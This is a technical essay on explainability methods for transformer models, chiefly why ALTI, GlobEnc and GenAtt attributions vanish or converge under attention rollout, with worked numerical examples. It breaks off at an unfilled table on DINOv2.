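ALTI, the method whose maps came out almost empty on ViT Base, uses ReLU to give a token a score of zero if removing its contribution would not shorten the layer's output vector. The score depends on the contribution's direction as much as its size, so ReLU can remove a large contribution and keep a tiny one. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) developed the method for text models, where it did very well, in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. The positions of the zeros in the layer maps determine whether they empty the final map.

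### How ALTI scores a token

The method analyses the attention block, which consists of attention, the residual connection and layer normalisation. It starts by splitting the block's output for token i, written y, into one vector per input token:

y = T(1) + T(2) + … + T(J) + bias terms

T(j) is the vector that token j contributes to token i. It combines token j's value vectors from all heads, weighted by attention and rescaled by the normalisation step. Token i's own vector, T(i), also includes what the residual connection carries over from the previous layer. These vectors add up exactly to token i's output once the bias terms, which belong to no token, are included.

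The next step is to turn each vector into a number. Kobayashi and colleagues, who worked out this decomposition in 2021, used the vector's Euclidean length, and GlobEnc builds on their measure. Lengths are never negative, so GlobEnc needs no ReLU. Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for using a different measure. First, the vectors T(j) point in widely varying directions, especially in the first layers, and length ignores direction. Second, a few dimensions of a transformer's vectors often hold disproportionately large values, and Euclidean length squares these values, which makes them dominate the result.

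ALTI therefore measures how close each vector is to the output, using Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences in all dimensions. Writing ‖y‖ for the sum of the absolute values in y, the formulas are:

raw score of token j = ‖y‖ − ‖y − T(j)‖

contribution of token j = max(0, raw score of j) / sum over all tokens k of max(0, raw score of k)

The max is the ReLU. The division makes each row sum to one, and rollout then multiplies the layer maps:

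R = C(L) × … × C(2) × C(1)

The paper's formula adds no identity matrix, because the residual connection is already inside T(i).

The raw score is the amount by which the output y gets shorter when token j's vector, T(j), is subtracted from it. A token that supplied nothing scores exactly zero, and a negative score means the output would be longer without the token.

### Two rows worked by hand

The examples below use two dimensions and no bias terms. The output of the CLS token is (2, 1) in the first example, with an L1 norm of 3, and (1, 1) in the second, with an L1 norm of 2.

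| Example and token | Vector supplied | Output without it | Its length | Raw score | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, CLS | (3, 2) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First, patch 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| First, patch 2 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Second, CLS | (4, −3) | (−3, 4) | 7 | −5 | 0 |
| Second, patch 1 | (−3, 4) | (4, −3) | 7 | −5 | 0 |

In the first example, the row is (1, 0, 0), with all the weight on the CLS token. Scoring by Euclidean length would have given about 0.72, 0.14 and 0.14. In the second example, the two vectors are long and nearly cancel, so each is farther from the output than the zero vector is. ReLU sets both scores to zero, so the normalisation divides zero by zero.

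Even a vector that points exactly along the output can score zero. If the output is (1, 1) and its parts are (3, 3) and (−2, −2), the first part overshoots the output so far that removing it leaves a vector with an L1 length of 4, compared with 2 for the full output. The first part's raw score is therefore 2 − 4 = −2, which ReLU sets to zero.

For weak contributions, the sign of the raw score depends on small differences in direction. Suppose that two patches supply equally long vectors, (0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.2), to the output (2, 1), whose L1 length is 3. Without the first vector, the output's length is 2.9, so the first patch scores 0.1. Without the second, the length is 3.1, so the second patch's raw score is −0.1, which ReLU changes to zero. If the directions of weak vectors were unrelated to the output's direction, ReLU would remove about half of them.

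### Why clip at all?

Ferrando and colleagues justify the cut-off only briefly. They say that a vector closer to the output contributes more, and they neglect any vector whose distance from the output exceeds the output's own length. The cut-off also removes negative scores, which rollout cannot use because it treats each row as proportions. Without ReLU, the first example's raw scores of 1, −1 and −1 add up to −1, and dividing by that total turns them into −1, 1 and 1. The CLS token would then have the only negative score, even though its vector is closest to the output. An experiment that tests ReLU by removing it therefore needs another way to keep the scores positive, such as a tiny floor in place of zero.

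The results on text are the best argument for the method as a whole. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on three pretrained text models: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average drop in probability when at most half of the text is removed, and higher is better. The table shows the BERT results, with the best of five gradient-based variants in the third column.

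| Task | ALTI | Best gradient method | GlobEnc | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short sentences (SST-2) | 0.317 | 0.223 | 0.174 | 0.074 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.255 | 0.111 | 0.118 | 0.076 |
| Sentiment of IMDB film reviews | 0.308 | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.090 |
| Singular or plural verb | 0.372 | 0.317 | 0.251 | 0.108 |

ALTI also scored best on comprehensiveness for the other two models on every task. In a separate test of ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, ALTI's explanations were more similar across models than those of the gradient methods. Facebook Research has adapted ALTI's successor, *ALTI+*, to the NLLB-200 translation models and suggests that it might help detect hallucinated translations.

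None of this evidence isolates the effect of the ReLU. The closest experiment compared ALTI with Kobayashi and colleagues' vector lengths, using Euclidean measures for both. On short sentences with BERT, ALTI scored 0.300 and the lengths 0.134. But ALTI differs in two ways, by measuring distance and by clipping, so the gain could come entirely from measuring distance.

Comprehensiveness also fails to detect many zeros, because it never removes more than half of the tokens. If 40% of the words in a review score exactly zero, the order in which those words are ranked doesn't affect the result. Large groups of tied patches can matter much more in the image tests in *SkipPLUS*.

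The main objection to clipping is that it discards opposition. In the first example, removing patch 1 changes the output's length by 1, as much as removing the CLS token's own vector does, but in the opposite direction. ALTI nevertheless gives the CLS token all of the attribution and patch 1 none. It also gives zero to any patch that opposes the output, whether slightly or strongly. A user who wants to know which patches affected the output in either direction loses that information before the layer maps are multiplied.

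### How zeros pass through a product

ALTI's layer maps have no negative entries, so routes cannot cancel each other. A patch gets a positive score if at least one of its routes has only positive entries, and a score of exactly zero otherwise.

A three-token example shows that a patch can both gain and lose a score as the layers are multiplied. Let the CLS row of the second layer be (0.7, 0.3, 0), in the order CLS, patch 1, patch 2. In the first layer, let the CLS row be (1, 0, 0), the row of patch 1 be (0.4, 0, 0.6) and the row of patch 2 be (0, 0, 1). The CLS row of the product is

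0.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0.4, 0, 0.6) + 0 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.82, 0, 0.18)

Patch 2 has a value of zero in the second layer but a final attribution of 0.18, because it contributed to the position of patch 1 in the first layer. Patch 1 has a value of 0.3 in the second layer but a final attribution of zero, because its contribution to every position in the first layer, including its own, was set to zero.

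If the zeros fall at random, multiplication quickly fills them in. Take a model with 785 tokens, as in ViT Base with 8-pixel patches, and suppose that every token keeps its own entry while ReLU removes 99% of the other entries at random. Each row then has about nine positive entries. The number of input tokens with a positive score in the CLS row grows roughly as follows:

| Layers multiplied | Tokens with a positive score |
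|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 450 |
| 4 | 781 |

If the zeros were scattered at random, almost none would remain after four layers, even though each layer map consists almost entirely of zeros. To leave 90% of the map empty after 12 layers, ReLU would have to remove so much that each token received something from only about 0.44 other tokens per layer on average. That would be extraordinarily severe, so the zeros behind the maps in *SkipPLUS* more likely form a pattern, such as many tokens depending on the same few sources, or fill whole rows.

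If every token keeps a positive entry for itself, adding layers cannot turn a positive score into an exact zero, because the route that stays at the patch's own position keeps a positive weight. The score can still become very small. In the three-token example, patch 1's score became zero only because its own entry in the first layer was zero.

### Two ways to an empty map

The explanation can be empty even when the rows are normalised. If the CLS token's whole score stays on itself in every layer, as in the first worked example, each CLS row is (1, 0, 0), and so is the CLS row of the product. That row still sums to one, but the explanation leaves out the CLS token's score for itself, and the remaining patch scores are all zero. The same happens if some of the score moves to patches in the upper layers but all of it returns to the CLS token in lower layers.

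ReLU can also remove a whole row, as in the second worked example. Ferrando and colleagues give no rule for this case, so the outcome depends on the code. Normalising the row then divides zero by zero, which in ordinary computer arithmetic gives NaN ("not a number"). Multiplying NaN by anything, even zero, gives NaN, so one such row in any layer below the last would turn the whole product into NaN. Many programs guard against this. For example, PyTorch's standard normalisation function never divides by less than a tiny positive number, so a row of zeros stays a row of zeros. The map then loses whatever share the upper layers had assigned to that token.

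If ReLU sets every entry in the last layer's CLS row to zero, the whole map is empty, because every route in the explanation starts at that row. In a lower layer, a row of zeros removes only the routes that pass through its token.

ReLU can zero a whole row only under fairly extreme conditions. It removes token i's own entry only if the rest of the output, meaning the other tokens' vectors plus the bias terms, is at least as long as the output itself. The token's own vector must therefore cancel much of the rest. The same condition must hold for every other token in the row.

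### What this means for ViT Base

ALTI's failure on ViT Base fits either explanation, and *SkipPLUS* doesn't show which is correct. The total of the CLS row would help distinguish them, since only empty rows would have reduced it. Mehri and colleagues released their code, so readers should also be able to check how it handles a row that ReLU has emptied.

The remedy from Mehri and colleagues adds up several products, all of which leave out the lower half of the network. They report that it improved the text methods on every measure, and their charts include ALTI on ViT Base. Each product starts with the CLS row of the last layer, so if that row had been empty, all the products would have been empty too. The CLS token also can't have held all the attribution throughout the upper half. For at least a good share of the images, some patches must have had positive scores until the product reached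 the lower layers.

If those patches then fell to exactly zero, some lower layer must have set their diagonal entries to zero, because otherwise the route through their own positions would have stayed open. The lower layer maps of ViT Base should therefore have many zeros on the diagonal, and those of EVA Large, where ALTI worked, should have fewer. Neither paper reports the diagonals, but if they are positive, the dark patches in the published maps held small scores rather than exact zeros, and ReLU would be a less direct cause than the paper suggests.

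ALTI's published formulas are for models like BERT, which normalise after adding the residual. ViT normalises before attention, so the formulas had to be adapted. Mehri and colleagues don't describe the adaptation and refer readers to the original papers for the mathematics. A different treatment of the residual vector would change both y and T(i), and therefore the entries that ReLU removes.

### Zeros that come from the software

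Even attention rollout, whose weights are always positive, can produce exact zeros, because some implementations delete the smallest weights first. Abnar and Zuidema's rule has no such step. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, an open-source implementation, lists removing the lowest attention weights among its "tweaks and tricks", and its example sets the discard ratio (the fraction to delete) to 0.9. Orobix's *vit explainability* also has a discard ratio for a gradient-based rollout, but InterpretDL's rollout function has none.

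The *AttentionRollout* code in PnPXAI, a toolkit for explaining models, deletes weak entries from each layer map. By default, it combines the heads by taking the smallest weight that any head gives to each pair of tokens, so a patch scores well only if every head attends to it. It then sets the lowest 90% of the entries in the layer map to zero, averages the result with the identity matrix, and rescales each row to sum to one. The identity matrix ensures that no row is empty, so the rescaling never divides by zero.

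The 90% applies to the whole map rather than to each row, so rows with evenly spread weights tend to lose more of them. With 197 tokens, a layer map has 38,809 entries, of which about 3,881 survive. Suppose each of the 196 patches gives a combined weight of 0.04 to each of 20 other patches, while the CLS token gives only 0.005 to every token. The patches' rows then contain 3,920 entries larger than any in the CLS row, which is more than the number that survive. The CLS row therefore loses all its weights on the patches, and after the code adds the identity matrix and rescales the row, it is (1, 0, 0, …, 0).

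If this happens in every layer, the explanation is empty, even though every row of every layer map sums to one. The developers meant to exempt the CLS token from deletion, but the exemption covers at most the token's weight on itself, which the explanation excludes.

A completely empty map is probably rare, because one layer in which the CLS row keeps some patches is usually enough to restore nonzero scores. If the surviving entries were scattered at random, about 10% of the patches would still be at zero after two layers and almost none after three. Setting weak contributions to zero can still change the ranking, because it removes many weak routes that together might have carried a large share of the attribution.

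PnPXAI allows any discard ratio from 0 to 0.95, so the effect is easy to test. Setting the ratio to 0 turns off the deletion, and any zeros that disappear came from the threshold. Two studies that both report "attention rollout" may have used different discard ratios or different rules for combining heads, so comparing them requires knowing both.

Unfinished code can also produce an empty map. *ALTI attribution method* (gsarti, August 2023) proposed adding ALTI to Inseq, a library for explaining text models. The draft ran on GPT-2 without an error but returned zeros, because the code for computing the contributions contained only placeholders.

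## What do normalisation and the residual term change?

GenAtt applies a ReLU to its layer maps and does not normalise their rows, yet its scores did not vanish on any model in *SkipPLUS*. This is because GenAtt adds the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, after the ReLU and without scaling it. ALTI and GlobEnc measure the residual connection as part of the layer map, so a token's weight on itself can become small or, in ALTI, zero.

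### How GenAtt combines its layers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, build each layer map A′ from the gradient-weighted attention. The accumulated map R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it:

A′ = average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention weight)

R ← R + A′R

Attention weights are positive, so the ReLU removes exactly the entries with a negative gradient, where a larger weight would lower the class score. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) tries two alternatives. The complete gradient keeps the negative entries to preserve information, but this also lets routes cancel each other. The absolute gradient makes every entry non-negative without clipping any to zero, and is meant to remove the influence of the classifier.

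Since R + A′R equals (I + A′)R, a 12-layer model multiplies 12 matrices of the form I + A′. Multiplying out the brackets gives

R = I + (sum of the 12 layer maps) + (sum of the 66 products of two maps) + … + A′(12) … A′(1)

The identity matrix contributes only the CLS token's score for itself, which the explanation leaves out. The sum of the layer maps keeps the patches visible. If a patch has an entry of 0.01 in the CLS row of all 12 layers, the sum gives it 0.12, whereas a single route that uses an entry of 0.01 in every layer has a weight of 10⁻²⁴. Without the identity matrix, the explanation would consist only of routes that use an entry from every layer.

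Comparing 0.12 with one route is a little unfair because there are many routes. If every entry of a map with 197 tokens were 0.01, the 66 products of two maps would add 66 × 197 × 0.0001 = 1.3 to each score, about ten times the 0.12 from summing the single maps. Which part dominates depends on the row sums. If every row of A′ sums to r, the products of two maps total 66r² per row and the single maps total 12r, so the products are 5.5r times as large. The single maps dominate only when r is well below 0.18.

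### GenAtt is close to a plain sum

Cui and Fan carried out the same expansion and measured the entries. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the average entry in ViT Base was 0.0000212, and only 1,066 of the 2.3 billion entries reached 0.1. With 197 tokens, the average row sum is about 0.0042. The table compares what would happen if every row had that sum with the original rule, whose layer maps are 0.5 I + 0.5 A. It splits the total of the CLS row by the number of layers in which a route passes through an attention entry rather than the identity matrix.

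| Attention entries on the route | Attention rollout, 12 layers | GenAtt, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 95.1% |
| One | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Two or more | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The original rule expands in the same way, but every term has the same weight, 1/4,096, and the products far outnumber the single maps. Attention rows sum to one, so none of these products shrinks. Products of five, six or seven maps account for 61% of the total. In GenAtt, by contrast, the patches get nearly all their score from single layers. Without the identity matrix, the total in this example would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

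The average row sum probably understates the products, because the contributions are not spread evenly over the rows. In the last layer, only the CLS row can affect the classification, so every other row has a gradient of zero. A layer map totals about 0.82 on average. If the last layer's map has that total, its CLS row sums to 0.82 instead of the average 0.0042.

Cui and Fan's second test is therefore better evidence. They removed patches in the order given by GenAtt, then in the order given by the sum of the layer maps alone, and the results were nearly identical. For two other models, LXMERT and DETR, they report only the sizes of the entries, which are again mostly tiny.

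In the appendix of *SkipPLUS*, Mehri and colleagues found that replacing GenAtt's rollout with a sum neither improved nor harmed it, as one would expect if GenAtt were already close to a sum. They do not draw this connection.

GenAtt thus avoids vanishing attributions but sacrifices the purpose of multiplication, which is to trace how information mixes below each layer. The gradient covers what happens above the layer, but only the products account for mixing below it. Suppose that patch 1 passes information to the position of patch 2 in the first layer, that the CLS token reads it from that position in the second, and that the corresponding entry in each layer's map is 0.01. GenAtt gives patch 2 a score of 0.01 for the second step. Patch 1 gets only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, even if everything the CLS token read at that position came from patch 1.

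### The case against GenAtt

Cui and Fan object to the products even where they are small. An attention weight is a proportion, so multiplying it by another proportion makes sense. But GenAtt first multiplies each weight by a gradient, which turns it into an amount of output. If a model predicts a length in metres, each entry of A′ is also in metres, and GenAtt adds these entries to products of two maps, which are in square metres, and products of three, which are in cubic metres.

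The objection matters in practice because changing the units of the model's output can change which patch ranks first, even though the model is the same. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10, so the single maps grow tenfold and the products of two maps grow a hundredfold. Suppose one patch gets 0.05 from the single maps and 0.001 from the products, while a second gets 0.04 and 0.003. The first patch leads by 0.051 to 0.043 before the change, and the second leads by 0.7 to 0.6 after it.

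Cui and Fan use a toy model with three tokens and three layers to show how the products can outweigh the single maps. At first, the single maps give the two patches 0.0472 and 0.0496, and the products add only 0.0010 and 0.0013. With inputs 10,000 times larger, the single maps give 473 and 496, while the products give 4.8 million and 8.6 million. The example is artificial, because it holds the attention weights fixed while the inputs change, and a real vision transformer normalises the vectors before each attention step. But it shows that nothing in GenAtt's rule keeps the products small. Cui and Fan found that the products are small in ViT Base, and they warn that other models could behave differently.

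Their other objection concerns gradients in general. Multiplying a weight by its gradient treats the network as if it were linear, which can hide an important input. For example, suppose an output rises with an input until the input reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, yet setting the input to 0 would change the output.

These arguments do not prove that GenAtt's maps are poor in practice. Cui and Fan propose a replacement based on integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one. They chose not to compare it with GenAtt on the usual tests because they consider those tests flawed. GenAtt did score below GradCAM on EVA Large, a model on which its attributions did not vanish, and that result is the measured reason for caution.

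### Normalising before or after adding the identity

"Normalised rollout" can mean several calculations. The table shows five of them for the same CLS row, whose raw entries are 0 for the CLS token, 0.01 for patch 1 and 0.03 for patch 2. The last column assumes that every row in all 12 layers has the same sum.

| Treatment of the layer map | Resulting CLS row | Row sum | Total after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
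| Left as it is | 0, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Identity added | 1, 0.01, 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
| Averaged with the identity | 0.5, 0.005, 0.015 | 0.52 | 0.0004 |
| Identity added, then rows normalised | 0.96, 0.01, 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows normalised, then averaged with the identity | 0.5, 0.125, 0.375 | 1 | 1 |

GenAtt only adds the identity. Averaging with the identity instead would divide every score by 4,096 over 12 layers without changing the ranking.

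The last two treatments both keep the total at one but can produce very different explanations. If the code adds the identity first, the patches hold 4% of the row and the CLS token keeps the rest, whereas normalising first gives the patches 50%, however small their raw entries were. The general rule in *SkipPLUS* normalises first. Applying it to GenAtt would make the products of several maps dominate, as they do in attention rollout. It would also give a row of tiny entries the same influence as a row of large ones, and it could not normalise the rows of zeros in the last layer.

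Chefer and colleagues also encountered this imbalance, noting that the accumulated scores are typically small because of the gradients. They want a token's own content and the information it received from other tokens to count equally, so for models that process text and images in separate streams, they subtract the identity from R, normalise each row of the remainder, and add the identity back before combining the streams. They do not do this for models that use only self-attention, such as ViT.

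Rescaling the finished map for display is a separate operation, which comes after the multiplication and leaves the ranking as it is.

An earlier method from the same team adds another kind of normalisation. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* replaces the attention weight with a relevance score. It assigns the chosen class a relevance of 1 and passes this back through the network, keeping the total constant. At a residual connection, this can split a relevance of 1 into two large amounts of opposite sign, such as 101 and −100. The method therefore divides the total between the two branches in proportion to their absolute sizes, here about 0.502 and 0.498. Matrix multiplication inside attention does not always preserve the total, and the same correction restores it.

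This bookkeeping does not set the row sums of the layer maps to any particular value, because the method then combines the relevance scores with gradients, as GenAtt does with attention weights. The identity matrix, which the method adds last, protects the patch scores as it does in GenAtt. The charts in *SkipPLUS* do not include this method, so its immunity to vanishing attributions is a prediction from the formula.

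### How GlobEnc builds the residual into the map

*GlobEnc* splits token i's output into one vector per input token, as ALTI does, and includes the residual connection in token i's own vector. ALTI stops after the layer's first normalisation step, whereas GlobEnc passes every contribution through both normalisation steps. At each step, GlobEnc subtracts the contribution's own mean, divides by the standard deviation of token i's complete vector, and multiplies by the learned factors. The feed-forward part is non-linear, so GlobEnc cannot split that part's output among the tokens. It omits this output, except for its effect on the standard deviation.

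Entry (i, j) of the layer map is the Euclidean length of the resulting vector. This makes a ReLU unnecessary, but it also means GlobEnc ignores cancellation. If two patches contribute (4, −3) and (−4, 3), they have no joint effect on the output, but each gets a score of 5.

GlobEnc then multiplies the layer maps without adding an identity matrix, because their diagonals already include the residual. The paper describes row normalisation only for a comparison that averages vector lengths with the identity matrix, not for these maps.

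The experiments on BERT show how much the residual term matters. The table gives the rank correlation between rolled-out scores and gradient-based saliency for sentiment (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Layer map | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half identity | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
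| Attention weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths alone | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, half identity | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation step | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc, with both normalisation steps | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

All three maps built from attention weights have rows that sum to one, so they have the same total. The third does much better than the second, and differs from it only in how much weight each token keeps. The researchers took that weight from GlobEnc's vector lengths. In BERT, tokens mostly preserve their own content, so an equal split mixes them too fast. If each token kept 80% at every layer, the path that stays on the same token through 12 layers would have a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.0002 for an equal split.

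The method in the row for vector lengths alone multiplies 12 maps with neither an identity matrix nor row normalisation, and still reaches correlations of 0.43 to 0.47. Omitting both is therefore not enough to destroy the ranking, at least on BERT. These correlations measure agreement with another attribution method and don't directly measure faithfulness.

The collapse after adding only the first normalisation step probably happens because including one step without the other distorts the lengths. Both steps have a few unusually large or small learned factors, and in BERT the factors of one step tend to offset those of the other.

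### Why did GlobEnc fail on EVA Large?

If the code used the published formula without normalising rows, its scores should have grown rather than shrunk. A vector can't be longer than the summed lengths of its parts, so each row sums to at least the length of the layer's output, ignoring bias terms and the omitted feed-forward part. When the learned factors are close to one, layer normalisation gives a vector of 768 components a length of about √768, or 28. After multiplying 12 layers, each row would therefore sum to at least 28¹², around 2 × 10¹⁷.

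Growing scores can also make the map unusable. If rows summed to 60, the average score after 24 layers would be around 10⁴⁰, too large for the 32-bit format, but the scores after 12 layers would still fit. That would match the failure on EVA Large and the success on ViT Base.

The results for PLUS, the summing remedy in *SkipPLUS*, make this unlikely. PLUS adds products that start at different layers, the longest of which covers the whole network. If every layer multiplied the total by 28 or more, the longest product would dominate the sum, and PLUS would return almost the same map as rollout. But Mehri and colleagues report that PLUS clearly improved GlobEnc. Unless they rescaled each map before adding it, which their formula does not do, the row sums cannot have been much greater than one. Their code may have normalised the rows, or their adaptation of GlobEnc to ViT's different order of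 normalisation steps may have produced smaller lengths.

| Possible cause on EVA Large | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| ReLU in the layer maps | Excluded, because GlobEnc has none |
| Cancellation between positive and negative scores | Excluded, because lengths are never negative |
| Scores too large to store | Unlikely, because PLUS improved the maps |
| The different position of the normalisation steps | Not enough alone, because ViT Base has the same layout and did not fail |
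| Row sums below one | Possible if the code did not normalise the rows |
| Most of the score going to the CLS token or a few patches | Possible with or without row normalisation |
| An unsuitable colour scale | Possible, because the evidence of failure is only pictures |

Normalising each row before multiplying the layer maps would separate the two most plausible causes. If the patches reappear, the row sums were too small. If the patches stay dark even though the CLS row now sums to one, most of the score has gone to the CLS token or to a few patches.

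## What is lost when every row still sums to one?

A rollout whose rows all sum to one cannot vanish, but its rows can become equal. This effect, called row convergence, grows stronger with depth. The final map may look normal, but it is the same for every output token. In a photograph with a dog on the left and a cat on the right, a position on the dog would have the same explanation as a position on the cat.

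How much is lost depends on what the model outputs. If a classifier reads only the CLS token, its explanation is a single row, which can still rank the patches. But if a model labels every pixel or word, converged rows cannot explain why two positions received different labels.

### Measuring the difference between rows

The Dobrushin coefficient, written κ, measures how far a row-stochastic matrix P is from having equal rows:

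κ(P) = ½ × the largest value, over all pairs of rows, of the summed absolute differences between their entries

κ is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows share no token. The table shows κ for the three-token example from the original rollout rule. The middle columns give half the summed difference for each pair of rows, and κ is the largest of the three.

| Matrix | CLS and patch 1 | CLS and patch 2 | Patch 1 and patch 2 | κ |
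|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second layer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product of both | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The product's coefficient, 0.3, is below 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The coefficient of a product never exceeds the product of the coefficients, because each row of the product is a weighted average of the first layer's rows. In the second layer, patch 1 has the weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and patch 2 has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both patches put at least 0.1 on each of the three first-layer rows, so 0.3 of their weight adds the same amounts to both averages. Only the other 0.7 can come from different rows, and any two first-layer rows differ by at most 0.5, so the two averages differ by at most 0.35.

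Softmax weights are always positive, so any two attention rows overlap at least a little and every layer has a κ below one. This doesn't guarantee convergence because, as Biccari and colleagues point out, the layers' coefficients could approach one with depth, and their product might then not tend to zero.

They also show that averaging with the identity matrix limits how much each layer can lower a bound built by multiplying the layers' coefficients. With d tokens, the averaged layer map has a κ of at least (d − 2) / (2(d − 1)), which is 0.497 for 197 tokens, so the bound can fall by only about half per layer. Uniform attention gives almost exactly that rate. If every token attends equally to all tokens, the rows differ only through the identity matrix's contribution, and κ is exactly 1/2 after one layer and 1/4,096 after 12.

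### One common row

Let v be the average of all the rows of a rollout R. Biccari and colleagues prove that every row is close to v when κ is small:

κ(R) ≤ largest summed absolute difference between a row and v ≤ 2 × (d − 1)/d × κ(R)

In the three-token example, v is (0.28, 0.28, 0.43). The row for patch 2 is furthest from v, with a summed difference of 0.37, between the bounds of 0.3 and 0.4. The paper claims no novelty for the mathematics, which comes from the classical theory of Markov chains. Its contribution is to apply that theory to rollout. Applying it also gives a reason for scoring inputs by column sums, since the column sums divided by d are the entries of v.

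The coefficient κ measures only whether the rows agree with each other, so it is zero if every row is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and also if every row is (1, 0, 0). The common row can therefore still give the input tokens very different weights, and a CLS row from a fully converged rollout may still do well on deletion and insertion tests.

A less obvious loss is that the upper layers have little effect on the rollout. Suppose the product of the first eight layers of a 12-layer model has a κ of 0.01. The last four layers only take weighted averages of rows that already agree to within 0.01, so they can't move more than 1% of the CLS token's total from some patches to others, no matter what their attention looks like. If the CLS token picks out the dog in those layers, the rollout will hardly show it.

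### Tabular models of different depths

Biccari and colleagues measured this on transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers, three times each, and averaged each model's rollout over the test set. The last column gives the value that uniform attention would produce.

| Layers | Measured κ | κ with uniform attention |
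|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At every depth tested, the measured coefficient is between 1.3 and 1.9 times the uniform value. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the rollout rule and would probably appear in an untrained model too. The paper does not report coefficients for untrained models, so this is an inference. The models explained 69% to 70% of the variance in age whether they had 3 layers or 20, while κ fell by a factor of about 100,000.

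The common row's summed absolute distance from a uniform row was 0.13 to 0.16 in the trained models and 0.018 in the randomly initialised ones. Even the trained rows are fairly flat. A uniform row would give each variable 1.4% of the total, and the trained rows differ from that by about 15% of that value on average, so a typical variable gets about 1.2% or 1.6%.

In the random models, the distance was 0.018272 at every depth from 9 to 20 layers. One would expect this if the lower layers had already fixed the common row and the models shared the same random starting weights in those layers.

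The surviving differences may not mean much. Rankings from separately trained models correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80. On average, rollout shared between half and three-quarters of its top six variables with a gradient-based attribution method, but the correlation between the two methods across all 72 variables was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues did not change the inputs to test whether the top-ranked variables matter for the prediction.

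### How one token can take over the common row

An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from many other tokens, often without having much relevant content. According to a widely discussed explanation in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), softmax forces each token to distribute all of its attention even when nothing relevant is available, and the surplus collects on a few tokens. Rola, citing earlier work, notes that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to a separator token.

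Rollout can amplify a moderate sink. Suppose that in every layer each ordinary token gives a fraction a of its attention to the sink, and the sink gives a fraction b of its own attention to the ordinary tokens. In the common row, the sink's share is then

a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the sink ends up with 75% of the common row, although no other token gives it more than 30% of its attention in any layer. Convergence is fast enough to matter in practice, since the sink's share for an ordinary output token rises from 15% after one layer to 70% after 12.

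This calculation assumes the same attention matrix in every layer. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) does this with a single attention head, multiplying its matrix by itself until the result stops changing, and calls the scores TokenRank, after Google's PageRank. In a real rollout each layer has its own matrix, and a sink that exists only in the upper layers may not dominate, because the weight that reaches it there passes on to whatever its position attended to in the layers below.

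In language models, the sink often dominates. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found that rollout puts nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens a text in Llama models. The maps also looked alike for different texts, so here the explanation had lost much of its dependence on the input as well as on the output token.

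To quantify this, they trained an image classifier to recognise which text had produced a map, then tested it on maps from a language model it had not seen. On Qwen2-1.5B, the classifier was right 27.9% of the time with full rollout maps, 52.6% with the average of the single-layer attention matrices, and 76.5% with products of three layers. Multiplying a few layers together therefore doesn't erase the information that identifies the text. However, maps can do well on this test by looking similar across models, which is different from being faithful to any one of them.

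In causal language models (decoders), the bias towards the start of the text grows with depth. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that every token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added, regardless of the text's content.

Differences between rows can be useful before they disappear. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) uses them to speed up vision transformers by merging background patches. It multiplies averaged attention maps until the column sum of one token, the sink, passes a threshold, by default seven times the average. It then compares every token's row with the sink's, treating patches with similar rows as background and those with very different rows as foreground. On the classifier DeiT-Base, this cut computation by 35% and lowered accuracy only from 81.80% to 81.68%. Accuracy was 77.64% when rows were compared with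 a random token's row instead of the sink's.

The method stops multiplying early because the distances between rows shrink as more layers enter the product. Lee and colleagues put the first layer on the left of the product, the reverse of the original rule, so their matrix is not the usual explanation. Their results still suggest that the differences between rows hold information about which patches belong to an object. A converged rollout has lost those differences.

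### A collapsed rollout in a working model

Rola measured the coefficient on three sizes of DINOv2, using 512 images. The bound in the table is the product of the layerwise estimates ½(1 + κ(A)), averaged over the images.

| Model | Layers | κ of the averaged rollout | Mean layerwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|
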